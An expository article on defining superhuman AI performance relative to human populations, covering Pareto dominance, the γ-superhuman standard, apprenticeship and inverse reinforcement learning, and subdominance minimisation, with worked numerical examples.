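# Defining superhuman performance relative to distributions of human behaviour

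## What it means to outperform a group of people

In artificial intelligence, superhuman performance means doing a task better than humans do. Researchers have applied the term to chess programs, language models and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. Most tasks have no single human level of performance, although the term suggests one that every system is either above or below. People differ in how well they do the same job and in what they want from it. For example, one typist may aim for speed and another for accuracy.

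A claim that a system outperforms people is incomplete unless it specifies a reference population, one or more measures, and a rule of comparison. The reference population is the people or performances with which the system is compared. The rule might require the system to beat the mean of the human results, their median, some higher percentile, the best person, or every person on every measure. The same system, with the same results, can meet some of these rules and fail others.

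### Which people

Published definitions of advanced AI compare it with very different groups of people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses two standards. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence as a system that exceeds large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. To illustrate the second standard, it gives the example of tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The date matters because people do better work with better tools, so an undated standard would rise as the tools improve. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

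Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. They would rate its English writing, for example, against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is a much harder test than a comparison with all adults, most of whom write no English, because a system could then pass the median with any competent paragraph. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes "a well-educated adult" as its reference. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education because, they argue, real-world tasks require abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and improve at school.

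Sometimes the selection comes from how a test's creators recruit people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where the human scores on SuperGLUE came from. SuperGLUE is a collection of ten language-understanding tasks on which several systems had outscored the human baseline. For six of the tasks, its creators gave crowdworkers a short training round and kept only those who scored at or above the median. The human scores on those tasks therefore describe the better half of a pool of online workers, which is a usable reference population as long as readers know about the selection.

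### One measure, several rules

Even when the population is settled and there is only one thing to measure, whether a system outperforms the group can depend on the rule used to compare them. Suppose ten people do a task on which lower scores are better. Nine of them score 1 and the tenth scores 101, so the mean is (9 × 1 + 101) / 10 = 11. A system that scores 10 beats the mean but loses to nine of the ten people.

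The system beats the mean only because of the tenth person's high cost. If that cost drops from 101 to 21, the mean falls to 3 and the system no longer beats it, although neither the system nor the other nine people have changed. The mean can also make a system look worse than it is. If nine people have cost 10 and one has cost 0, the mean is 9, so a system with cost 9.5 does worse than the mean even though it beats nine of the ten people.

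A median or a percentile avoids this because it depends on how many people the system beats, not by how much. The median of the first group is 1, so the system with cost 10 fails. Morris and colleagues build their scale from percentiles of skilled adults. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th, and another level at the 99th. The top level is "Superhuman", which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates as outperforming 100% of humans. Because percentiles ignore distances, they can hide rare disasters. A system whose cost is slightly lower than most people's on most days, but a thousand times higher on a few, can still have an excellent median.

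The strictness of a comparison with the best person tested depends heavily on who was in the sample. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the highest human score in the sample, and note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. If an experimenter draws 100 people at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the top 1% of the population is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. In such a sample, a system could beat everyone tested and still perform below the top 1% of the population.

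A system can also be compared with people's pooled answers. If five people each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. A system that scores 90% would do better than each of the five but worse than their vote. Declerck and colleagues found that SuperGLUE mixed individual and pooled scores. Its human figure of 80% for a task about word meanings was an average of individual scores, which ran from 79% to 82%, while most of the other tasks used majority votes. They contrast this with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had to face Garry Kasparov. They ask benchmark makers to publish every annotator's individual answers, so that anyone can recompute the human figure under another rule and see how far apart the best and worst annotators were.

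*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, partly addresses this. It calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also calls for a brief justification of the human summary statistic, unless that statistic is the mean or the same one used for the model. The exemption for the mean is a weakness on skewed measures like the one above, where the mean needs justifying more than any other choice.

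### Several measures and unknown priorities

Most tasks have more than one measure, and then the reader needs a few more terms. A *demonstration* is one recorded human performance of a task, and the person who gives it is the *demonstrator*. A *cost feature* is one measured aspect of a performance, such as time or error, for which lower is better. *Cost weights* are the importance that a person gives to each cost feature. If a performance ξ (the Greek letter xi) has features f₁(ξ) to fₖ(ξ), and a person gives them the non-negative weights w₁ to wₖ, its total cost to that person is

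cost(ξ) = w₁f₁(ξ) + … + wₖfₖ(ξ).

An observer can record the features of a performance but usually can't see the weights the person gave them. A slow, accurate performance may come from someone who values accuracy or from someone who was just slow. One person's weights can also change. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) allow the standards behind each demonstration to vary with the demonstrator's growing experience, fatigue, or circumstances such as the weather on a drive.

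*Pareto dominance* lets us compare two performances without knowing the weights. One performance Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every cost feature, and *strictly* dominates it if it is also better on at least one. The dominating performance has no higher total cost for any non-negative weights. This is because if f₁ is no larger for the first performance than for the second, then w₁f₁ is no larger either, and the same holds for every other term in the sum. Conversely, if a performance is worse on even one feature, a person who puts all the weight on that feature will find it worse overall.

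Five demonstrations of an imaginary task show how this differs from the other rules. The cost features are time and error. Two systems, S and T, attempt the task. S has time 4 and error 4, written (4, 4), and T has (2.5, 2.5).

| Human result | Time | Error | Equal-weight total | Dominated by S (4, 4) | Dominated by T (2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 8 | no | no |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | no | yes |
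| C | 6 | 2 | 8 | no | no |
| D | 8 | 8 | 16 | yes | yes |
| E | 9 | 9 | 18 | yes | yes |
| Mean of the five | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 | yes | yes |

System S comfortably beats the human mean and the human median (the median is 6 on each feature). Yet B is both faster and more accurate than S, so every person who gives any weight to either feature will prefer B. S dominates only the two clumsy demonstrations, D and E, which make up 40% of the group and raise the mean to 5.6.

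T is a better system. Its equal-weight total is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, and the lowest human total is B's 6, so anyone who cares equally about time and error would choose T over every human performance in the table. T still dominates only B, D and E, or 60%, because A is faster and C is more accurate. Whether this matters depends on the weights. If w is the share of the weight given to time, A's weighted average is 2w + 6(1 − w) and T's is 2.5, so A's is lower when w exceeds 7/8. Someone in a great hurry could reasonably prefer A. By symmetry, someone who gives error more than 7/8 of the weight would prefer C.

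Only a system at (2, 2) or better dominates all five, since it has to match both A's time and C's error, which no person in the group did. Such a system satisfies A's demonstrator and C's demonstrator even if the first cared only about speed and the second only about accuracy, and it can do so without any information about either of them. But performing the task at (2, 2) may be impossible. If going faster always brings more errors, the best attainable performances form a boundary, the Pareto frontier, along which one feature improves only if the other gets worse, and (2, 2) may lie well beyond that boundary.

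### The definition of γ-superhuman

A requirement to dominate everyone may be impossible to meet, so it helps to have a standard that comes in degrees. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, supplied one. A system is *γ-superhuman* (γ is the Greek letter gamma), for a given set of cost features, if it Pareto dominates a human demonstration drawn from the reference population with probability at least γ. In symbols:

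P( f(ξ) ⪯ f(ξ̃) ) ≥ γ

Here ξ is the system's behaviour, ξ̃ is a randomly drawn human demonstration, f lists the cost features of each, and ⪯ means "no larger on every feature". A system with γ = 1 dominates every demonstration in the population and is *uniformly superhuman*.

If the reference population consists of only the five demonstrations, each equally likely, S is 0.4-superhuman and T is 0.6-superhuman. A system at (2, 2) would be uniformly superhuman.

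An intermediate γ gives the share of the population that a system matches or beats on every feature. It does not imply that the system has gone beyond the human range. In ordinary speech nobody would call S superhuman to any degree, because one of the five people beats it at everything. Human performances can be scored the same way. B dominates D and E and ties with itself, so it scores 60%, the same as T, although T beats B on both features.

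γ also differs from a percentile on each measure. S is faster than three of the five people (C, D and E) and more accurate than three (A, D and E), so it outperforms 60% of them on each measure but dominates only 40% (D and E). The gap can grow with the number of measures. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and propose reporting the share of the human sample that a system outperforms on each. A system above the median on all ten might dominate nobody, if everyone in the sample were better than it at something. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten must dominate at least 90% of people, because at most 1% beat it on any one faculty and so at most 10% beat it on at least one.

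The figure also depends on the population. Adding five more demonstrations as poor as E raises S from 40% to 70%, even though S has not improved and B still beats it. Adding a single reckless demonstration instead, with time 1 and error 10, lowers T from 60% to 50% and moves the point at which a system dominates everybody from (2, 2) to (1, 2). In slides on their paper, Ziebart and colleagues point out that the set of behaviours on the Pareto frontier that dominate everyone shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and can become empty.

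The choice of features matters as much. If time were the only feature, T would beat four of the five people, and a system at (2, 50) would match or beat all of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly criticises definitions of AGI as exceeding human performance, because they don't specify which tests to use, how to combine the results or what counts as success, and the party making the claim also chooses the tasks. Pareto dominance settles how to combine the features, but someone still has to choose which ones to record.

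### People and performances

"Better than 60% of humans" and "better than 60% of human performances" can be quite different claims, because one demonstrator may give many demonstrations. Suppose that one expert gave performances A, B and C, and that two beginners gave D and E, one each. S dominates only D and E, so a performance picked at random has a 40% chance of being one that S dominates. If we instead pick a person at random and then one of that person's performances, the chance rises to 67%, because two of the three people are beginners.

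Averaging each person's attempts changes the result again. The expert's three attempts average about (3.7, 3.7). T, at (2.5, 2.5), dominates that average and both beginners, so it outperforms all three people when their attempts are averaged, even though it dominates only 60% of the individual attempts. For tasks in which chance affects the outcome, Ziebart and colleagues suggest averaging repeated samples from the same demonstrator to estimate that person's usual behaviour. This is a sensible way to remove luck, but it also hides a person's best attempts, such as the expert's fastest and most accurate ones here.

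The distinction affects how much evidence a dataset provides. In the study that introduced the γ-superhuman standard, 20 people each performed 300 cursor-pointing tasks. Those 6,000 performances give a good picture of how these 20 people point, but any judgement about how other people would point still rests on a sample of only 20.

A learner that sees only features has to find behaviour that dominates most demonstrations without learning anyone's priorities, and it is not obvious that training on mediocre examples can produce such behaviour. It is also unclear when a result against recorded people extends to unrecorded people, tasks and conditions. Chess, driving and tests of AI raise the further question of which human a system has to beat before the public can learn what it needs to know from the word "superhuman".

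## Apprenticeship learning: matching or beating the average demonstrator

Imitation learning, also called apprenticeship learning, uses human examples to teach a system a task. Ziebart and colleagues describe its usual aim as matching or exceeding average human performance, which is a lower standard than dominating every demonstration. The field has produced precise guarantees about average performance, and the stricter standards build on these guarantees.

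### Copying actions and inferring costs

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a program on recorded pairs of situations and actions until it gives the highest possible probability to the actions people took. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, described a precursor of today's systems, a small neural network that produced a steering direction from camera and laser range finder images. Its first version learned from simulated road images, and a later one from watching a human driver. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call the method foundational for large-scale robot control. Its best-known weakness is that a small steering error can take the vehicle somewhere no demonstrator went, where the next error is likely to be larger. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low error on recorded actions does not guarantee success at the task. Also, if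 half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that averages their steering hits it. Even without these faults, cloning noisy demonstrators yields at best their most common action, as Ziebart and colleagues point out.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the costs that would explain why people acted as they did. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function (a cost function with its sign reversed) from observed, optimal behaviour. A program that knows the costs can plan for situations nobody recorded. It needs to do this on a motorway, because the traffic is different every time and replaying a recorded path would not work.

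Behaviour does not determine the costs. If all the weights are zero, for example, every possible behaviour is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward cannot be identified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

### Why matching the features is enough

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program can do as well as its demonstrator without ever finding the right weights. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In terms of costs, let f̄ be the average of the features over N demonstrations, and let F be the features that the program's behaviour produces on average. For any fixed weights w, the demonstrators' average cost is

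(1/N) Σ w·f(ξ̃ᵢ) = w·f̄,

where w·f is short for w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ. The program's expected cost is w·F. If F = f̄, the two costs are equal whatever w is. This is *feature matching*.

An approximate match gives an approximate guarantee. If F lies within a distance ε of f̄, then

|w·F − w·f̄| = |w·(F − f̄)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖F − f̄‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The second holds because Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1, so ‖w‖ is also at most 1.

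To find such behaviour, their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the set. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε. Finally, it mixes the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. If one policy has features (2, 8) and another has (8, 2), a fair coin toss between them gives (5, 5) on average, although no single run looks like that.

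Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator with five driving styles. One of the two researchers demonstrated each style for two minutes. The program reproduced the careful style with almost no collisions. It also copied a style in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, with the collision feature averaging 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the program's driving.

### A game against the worst weights

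Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, observed that under this guarantee the program will do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". They removed the upper limit on performance by assuming that the sign of each weight is known. For example, it is safe to assume that nobody wants more collisions, even though people may disagree about how much collisions matter compared with speed.

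They set the problem up as a game. The program chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make the policy look as bad as possible next to the demonstrators' average. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. In terms of costs, the program looks for the policy that minimises

max over w of (w·F − w·f̄).

The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the feature where the program compares worst with the average. If the program still does no worse than the average, it Pareto dominates the average performance.

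Such a policy always exists. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the program could compute the best policy for those weights, which would do at least as well as the demonstrators' average. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play does not change the value of this game as long as the program can mix policies. So some mixture does no worse than the average even when the opponent chooses second, and often it does better. In the previous example of five demonstrations, system S at (4, 4) beats the human mean of (5.6, 5.6) by 1.6 under any weights that sum to 1, and T at (2.5, 2.5) beats it by 3.1.

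Syed and Schapire compared their method with feature matching in a small driving simulator that had three features: speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, while another drove slowly and tried to crash.

| Demonstrator | Measure | Demonstrator's result | Feature matching | Game method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Speed | fast | fast | fast |
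| Fast | Collisions per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Speed | slow | slow | medium |
| Bad | Collisions per second | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |
| Bad | Times off the road per second | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| None | Speed | – | – | medium |
| None | Collisions per second | – | – | 0 |

The program that learned from the bad driver got the same results as the program that had no demonstrator, so its improvement must have come from the signs of the features. The program that learned from the fast driver had to stay at top speed to do no worse than this driver on speed, and it hit a car about every two seconds. Without a demonstrator, the program drove at medium speed and hit no cars.

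The method also depends on knowing whether each feature is good or bad. When a designer doesn't know, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. But to do no worse than the demonstrator on both, a program has to match the demonstrator exactly on that feature, which means imitating rather than improving.

### Maximum entropy and the learned cost

Many different mixtures of policies have the same average features, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated features, they take the one that shows no further preference for any path. When actions have predictable results, this distribution has the form

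P(ξ) ∝ exp(−cost(ξ)),

so a path that costs one unit less than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Training adjusts the weights by comparing averages. If the model's paths contain more of some feature than the demonstrations do, the weight on that feature rises. Training ends when the two averages agree.

A program that samples its behaviour from this distribution only matches the average, but it can do better by planning with the learned costs. Suppose three routes have costs of 1, 2 and 3, and the model assigns them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The average cost is then 1.42, while a planner that always takes the lowest-cost route has a cost of 1. In a task such as moving a cursor, the lowest-cost movement may be smoother than any a person has made, in which case the planner beats every demonstration on the learned cost.

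A learner surpasses its demonstrators on their own costs only if its learned weights are close to theirs. Ziebart and colleagues warned in 2022 that poor demonstrations can spoil the weights. Under the exponential formula, very costly performances are extremely improbable, so several of them in a dataset pull the weights towards values that make them more probable. Those values may not reflect the trade-offs the better demonstrators made, as a later test on cursor movements found.

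### Two weaknesses of the average

The five demonstrations show how poor examples worsen the result of feature matching. Their times and errors, in that order, were A (2, 6), B (3, 3), C (6, 2), D (8, 8) and E (9, 9). A program that matches their mean performs at (5.6, 5.6), which is better than D and E on both features but worse than B on both.

Deleting D and E, the obvious remedy, changes the mean to (3.67, 3.67) and lowers the equal-weight total by about a third, from 11.2 to 7.33. The program still dominates only D and E out of the original five demonstrations, because B is better on both features, A is faster and C is more accurate.

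Cleaning real data is also harder than deleting two obviously bad rows. In the 2008 study, Ziebart and colleagues had about 13,000 trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. Each of these criteria involves a judgement about what counts as a normal trip, and different criteria would give a different average.

Poor demonstrations can also harm the game method, even though it never does worse than the average. Suppose that the best attainable performances are those for which time multiplied by error equals 6.25, a curve that passes through T. With the original five demonstrations, the method chooses T, which dominates B, D and E. If E's error rises from 9 to 59, the mean becomes (5.6, 15.6). The mean error is now much easier to beat, so the method gives up accuracy for speed until it beats the mean by the same amount on both,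 at about (0.59, 10.59). Its guaranteed improvement over the mean grows from 3.1 to 5.0, but it now dominates only E, so the share of demonstrations it dominates falls from 60% to 20%.

The other weakness is that the proof, which covers "any fixed weights", requires the weights to be the same for every demonstration, though they may be unknown. Suppose instead that A's demonstrator cares only about time, C's cares only about error, and the other three weight the two equally. By their own demonstrators' standards, the five performances score 2, 3, 2, 8 and 9, where lower is better, for an average of 4.8. A program that exactly matches the mean of every feature scores 5.6 by each demonstrator's standard. This is worse than the demonstrators' average because A and C were each good at what their demonstrators cared about, and averaging the features discards that connection.

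The taxi study also made this assumption, fitting one set of weights to all 25 drivers. This did little visible harm to route prediction, which was the study's aim. On 7,403 trips the model had not seen, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route. But weights that predict taxi drivers well as a group may fit few of them individually.

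*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts demonstrations into groups with similar preferences and learns separate weights for each group. Within each group, the maximum-entropy method still matches the group's average.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, estimate how skilled each demonstrator is. They treat each person's recorded actions as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal ones in an unknown proportion, and use the differences between people to separate the two kinds. The method needs a few answers from an expert to identify which kind is optimal. In control tasks where only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were optimal, they report results comparable to training on the optimal demonstrations alone. The method assumes that one behaviour is optimal for everybody, so it can distinguish a beginner from an expert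 but can't represent two experts with different priorities.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) explains why maximum-entropy fitting can fail even when it accounts for how good each demonstrator is. Fitting tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. The paper constructs datasets that almost determine the best behaviour, but the reward fitted to them still has an error that does not shrink. Its alternative method keeps only the reward functions under which each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. The method needs this amount as an input, but nobody knows it for most human data.

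### When the average is the right target

Despite these weaknesses, the average is a practical target because the program can attain it whenever it can do what the demonstrators did. If it picks one of their performances at random and reproduces it, its features will on average equal the demonstrators' mean. No such argument applies to a point that dominates every demonstrator, such as (2, 2) in the example.

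An average is also fairly easy to estimate. In Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the number of demonstrations depends on the number of features k and not on the number of situations the program may meet. If each total lies between 0 and 1, it is enough to have

(2k / ε²) × ln(2k / δ)

demonstrations to come within ε of the demonstrator's cost with probability at least 1 − δ. For two features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,750. The formula covers the worst case, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in practice. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, a few demonstrations brought their program close to the expert's performance, while a program that copied the expert's actions needed many more.

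The average is the best target when the demonstrators are already near-optimal, want the same thing and differ only by luck. Suppose that everyone's true level is (3, 3) for time and error, and that chance moves each attempt up or down by as much as 1 on either feature. The mean of 100 attempts will be close to (3, 3). The best time and the best error among them will both be close to 2, but nobody's true level is (2, 2), so a program trained to reach it would be trying to match lucky results. In many tasks, however, chance hurts more than it helps, because a slip almost always adds time or error. Even the average of very good performers therefore tends to be somewhat worse than what they were trying to do.

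## Cursor pointing: outperforming each demonstration

A learner that targets average performance does worse when poor demonstrations lower the average, and its guarantee holds only if every demonstration reflects the same priorities. Comparing the learner with each demonstration separately avoids both problems. Ziebart and colleagues built a training method on this comparison in the 2022 paper that introduced the γ-superhuman standard. They tested it on recordings of people moving a cursor to a target on a computer screen. They note that almost all earlier work on learning from demonstrations of mixed quality had used computer-generated demonstrations.

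People vary a great deal even in this small task. Some recorded movements look like one smooth sweep, while others look like a rough approach followed by a correction. Priorities can differ too, since a miss matters less to someone closing a window than to someone choosing between "save" and "delete". The recordings don't show which differences come from skill and which from priorities.

### A guarantee for each demonstrator

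A performance that Pareto dominates another costs no more under any non-negative weights, and the method's central theorem applies this fact to each demonstration separately. Let wₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the weight that the i-th demonstrator gave to feature k on this occasion, which nobody needs to know. If the system's performance ξ dominates that demonstration, ξ̃ᵢ, then each term on the left below is no larger than the matching term on the right, so

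Σₖ wₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ fₖ(ξ) ≤ Σₖ wₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ fₖ(ξ̃ᵢ).

The left side is the system's total cost by this demonstrator's standards, and the right side is the demonstrator's own total cost. The proof treats each demonstration separately, so the weights can differ completely from one demonstration to the next.

In the example of five demonstrations, with time and error as the features (lower is better), T at (2.5, 2.5) dominates B (3, 3), D (8, 8) and E (9, 9). The theorem guarantees that each of those three demonstrators would find T at least as good as their own performance, however they weighed time against error. It doesn't guarantee this for A (2, 6) or C (6, 2). If A's demonstrator cared only about time and C's only about error, each would prefer their own performance, which scores 2 to T's 2.5. Because a single behaviour often can't satisfy people who want opposite things, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues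 (2025), in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, train imitators to support qualitatively different demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues extend the guarantee to costs that are weighted sums of increasing functions of the features. A demonstrator's cost might include the square of the time taken, so that each extra second adds more than the last. A shorter time still has a smaller square, so the same proof applies.

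The designer must know the sign of every feature's weight, as in Syed and Schapire's game. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) point this out in *Superhuman Fairness*, which applies the method to classification. The guarantee can fail if the demonstrator also cared about something nobody measured. For example, a cursor path could be faster and smoother than a person's and still cross a menu that opens when the cursor touches it.

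### Measuring the distance from dominance

A program that learns by small adjustments can't easily maximise γ directly, because γ changes in jumps. If S improves from (4, 4) to (3.1, 3.1), it dominates only D and E, and γ stays at 40%. At (3, 3) it matches B and γ jumps to 60%. A program that narrowly dominates its training examples may also fail to dominate new ones that are slightly better.

*Subdominance* addresses both problems by measuring how far a system is from beating a demonstration by a set margin. For a single feature, the absolute version is

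subdomₖ(ξ, ξ̃) = [αₖ(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)) + βₖ]₊.

The brackets with a plus sign are the *hinge* function, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The slope αₖ sets how fast the penalty grows as the system gets worse on feature k. The penalty reaches zero once the system beats the demonstration by a margin of βₖ/αₖ. If β is 1, the margin is 1/αₖ, so a steeper slope means a narrower margin.

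The penalties for each feature must then be combined, by adding them or taking the largest. If they are added, with α = β = 1, S and T have the following penalties.

| Demonstration | S: time | S: error | S: sum | T: time | T: error | T: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 6) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B (3, 3) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C (6, 2) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D (8, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
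| E (9, 9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 2.0 | | | 0.8 |

For example, S takes 2 units longer than A, and adding the margin of 1 gives a penalty of 3. D and E add no penalty because both systems beat them by more than the margin. T dominates B but is still penalised, because it is ahead by only 0.5 on each feature. If we take the largest penalty instead of the sum, the averages are 1.6 for S and 0.7 for T.

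Making a bad demonstration worse does not change these figures. Raising E's error from 9 to 59 moved the game method away from T along the curve time × error = 6.25. With the slopes above, T has the lowest average subdominance on that curve both before and after the change. It still dominates three of the five demonstrations, and no point on the curve dominates more.

The *relative* version of subdominance replaces the difference between the two costs with their ratio:

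relsubdomₖ(ξ, ξ̃) = [αₖ(fₖ(ξ)/fₖ(ξ̃) − 1) + βₖ]₊.

With β = 1, this penalty can reach zero only if the slope α is greater than 1. For a zero penalty, the system's cost must be at least 50% lower than the demonstration's when α = 2, and at least 20% lower when α = 5.

Ziebart and colleagues used ratios rather than differences because long pointing movements have much larger costs than short ones. When they tried differences on a long and a short task, the short task's margin was too wide and contained many demonstrations. The long task's margin contained few demonstrations, but these had too much influence on the learned weights. With ratios, the two tasks had similar margins and similar influence.

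### Why the measure ignores clumsy demonstrations

Subdominance also has an interpretation in terms of worst-case weights. Suppose that an opponent may give each feature any weight between 0 and αₖ, and wants the system to look as bad as possible next to one particular demonstration. The opponent should put the full weight αₖ on every feature where the system is worse, and zero on every feature where it is better. The system's cost then exceeds the demonstration's by

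Σₖ [αₖ(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃))]₊,

which is the summed subdominance with a margin of zero. In Syed and Schapire's game, the opponent chooses weights once, against the average of the demonstrations. Here the opponent chooses again for each demonstration. S beats the human mean by 1.6 under any weights that sum to 1. But when the opponent may give each feature a weight of up to 1, S loses by 2 to each of A, B and C.

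Another theorem in the 2022 paper concerns the distance between a system and a demonstration, which many imitation methods try to reduce. If we add up the differences on all features, ignoring their signs and weighting each by its slope, the total splits exactly into two parts:

distance = (the demonstration's weighted cost − the system's) + 2 × (subdominance with zero margin).

With slopes of 1, the distance between S and D is 4 + 4 = 8. S has zero subdominance, so the whole distance comes from D being worse, and a learner that reduced it would be copying D's clumsiness. S and A both have a total cost of 8, and the distance between them is 4, twice the subdominance of 2. Ziebart and colleagues argue that some suboptimality is inherent when demonstrations vary in quality, so an imitator has no reason to reduce it.

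### The learning algorithm

The method searches for cost weights whose optimal behaviour has the lowest average subdominance. It fixes β at 1 and learns the slopes from the data, using a small penalty on large slopes to keep the margins wide. Because it learns weights instead of a single movement, it can plan for targets in new places. The weights need not match any person's priorities, since the method selects them for the behaviour they produce.

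The algorithm repeats four steps. Suppose again that the best attainable performances satisfy time × error = 6.25, and that the program starts by weighting error four times as heavily as time.

**Step 1 is to find the best behaviour for the current weights.** Here the program minimises time + 4 × error along the curve, which gives (5, 1.25). In general, this step requires knowing the task's dynamics, meaning how each action changes the situation, or at least having a simulator. This is easy for a cursor and much harder for a car in traffic. Shah and colleagues call optimal control impractical for many realistic problems and object that a learned cost function limits how well the final behaviour can fit or outperform the demonstrations. Their later method drops this step and trains the behaviour directly on subdominance.

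**In step 2, the program finds the support demonstrations** for each feature, which are those on or inside that feature's margin. With slopes of 1, the time margin extends from 5 to 6 and includes A, B and C, while the error margin extends from 1.25 to 2.25 and includes only C. Demonstrations beyond the margin don't affect the update. The name comes from support vector machines, a standard classification method in which only the examples near the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies.

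**Step 3 updates the slopes.** The slope for a feature rises when the behaviour beats a support demonstration and falls when a support demonstration beats it. The best slope balances these two effects. On time, A and B beat system S by 2 and 1, a total of 3, while S beats C by 2, D by 4 and E by 5. S's leads total 6 if the margin includes both C and D, which outweighs the 3, but only 2 if it includes C alone. Apart from the small penalty on slopes, the best margin therefore ends at D, 4 units from S, which corresponds to a slope of 0.25. With this slope on both features, S's average subdominance falls from 2.0 to 1.3.

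This balance also shows that the average still has some influence. If the behaviour is worse than the human mean on a feature, its deficits outweigh its leads even when the margin includes every demonstration. A slope of zero then gives the lowest penalty, but at that slope the penalty is always 1 and improving the behaviour no longer reduces it. Shah and colleagues call this a degenerate solution. They suggest starting from a reasonable initial policy or keeping the slopes above zero, because a policy that at least matches the demonstrations' average avoids the problem. A large enough group of poor demonstrations can also affect the width of the margin, as D did for S.

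**Step 4: update the cost weights.** An exact update would require calculating how the best behaviour changes with each weight, so the algorithm uses a shortcut. It multiplies the weight of feature k by exp(η αₖ) for every support demonstration on that feature, where η is a small step size. In the example, with slopes of 1 and η = 0.2, time has three support demonstrations and error has one. The ratio of the time weight to the error weight therefore rises from 0.25 to about 0.37, and the best behaviour moves from (5, 1.25) to about (4.1, 1.5). The new behaviour is faster but less accurate, because more people were beating the program on speed. At T and points near it, each feature has two support demonstrations, so the ratio no longer changes.

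### Fisher consistency

Minimising a convenient substitute for the real goal can produce the wrong answer, even with unlimited data. An objective is *Fisher consistent* if minimising it leads to the best possible decision, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Some margin-based methods lack this property. Suppose people choose among three actions 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The first action is the best guess, but an earlier imitation method called maximum margin planning does best on its own objective by giving all three actions the same cost, so it doesn't favour the first.

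Ziebart and colleagues prove that subdominance is Fisher consistent if the program may also rescale the features. Each rescaling must be strictly increasing, so it changes the distances between performances but not which is better. With unrestricted rescaling, the program could make any behaviour dominate everything.

In the proof, the program can stretch each scale until every demonstration that a given behaviour dominates lies beyond the margin, where the penalty is zero. It can also squeeze the scale on the other side, so that demonstrations that beat the behaviour do so by almost nothing and their penalty is just the margin, 1. If the program uses the largest penalty across features, the average penalty becomes the share of demonstrations that the behaviour fails to dominate, which would be 0.6 for S and 0.4 for T. Minimising this share is the same as maximising γ.

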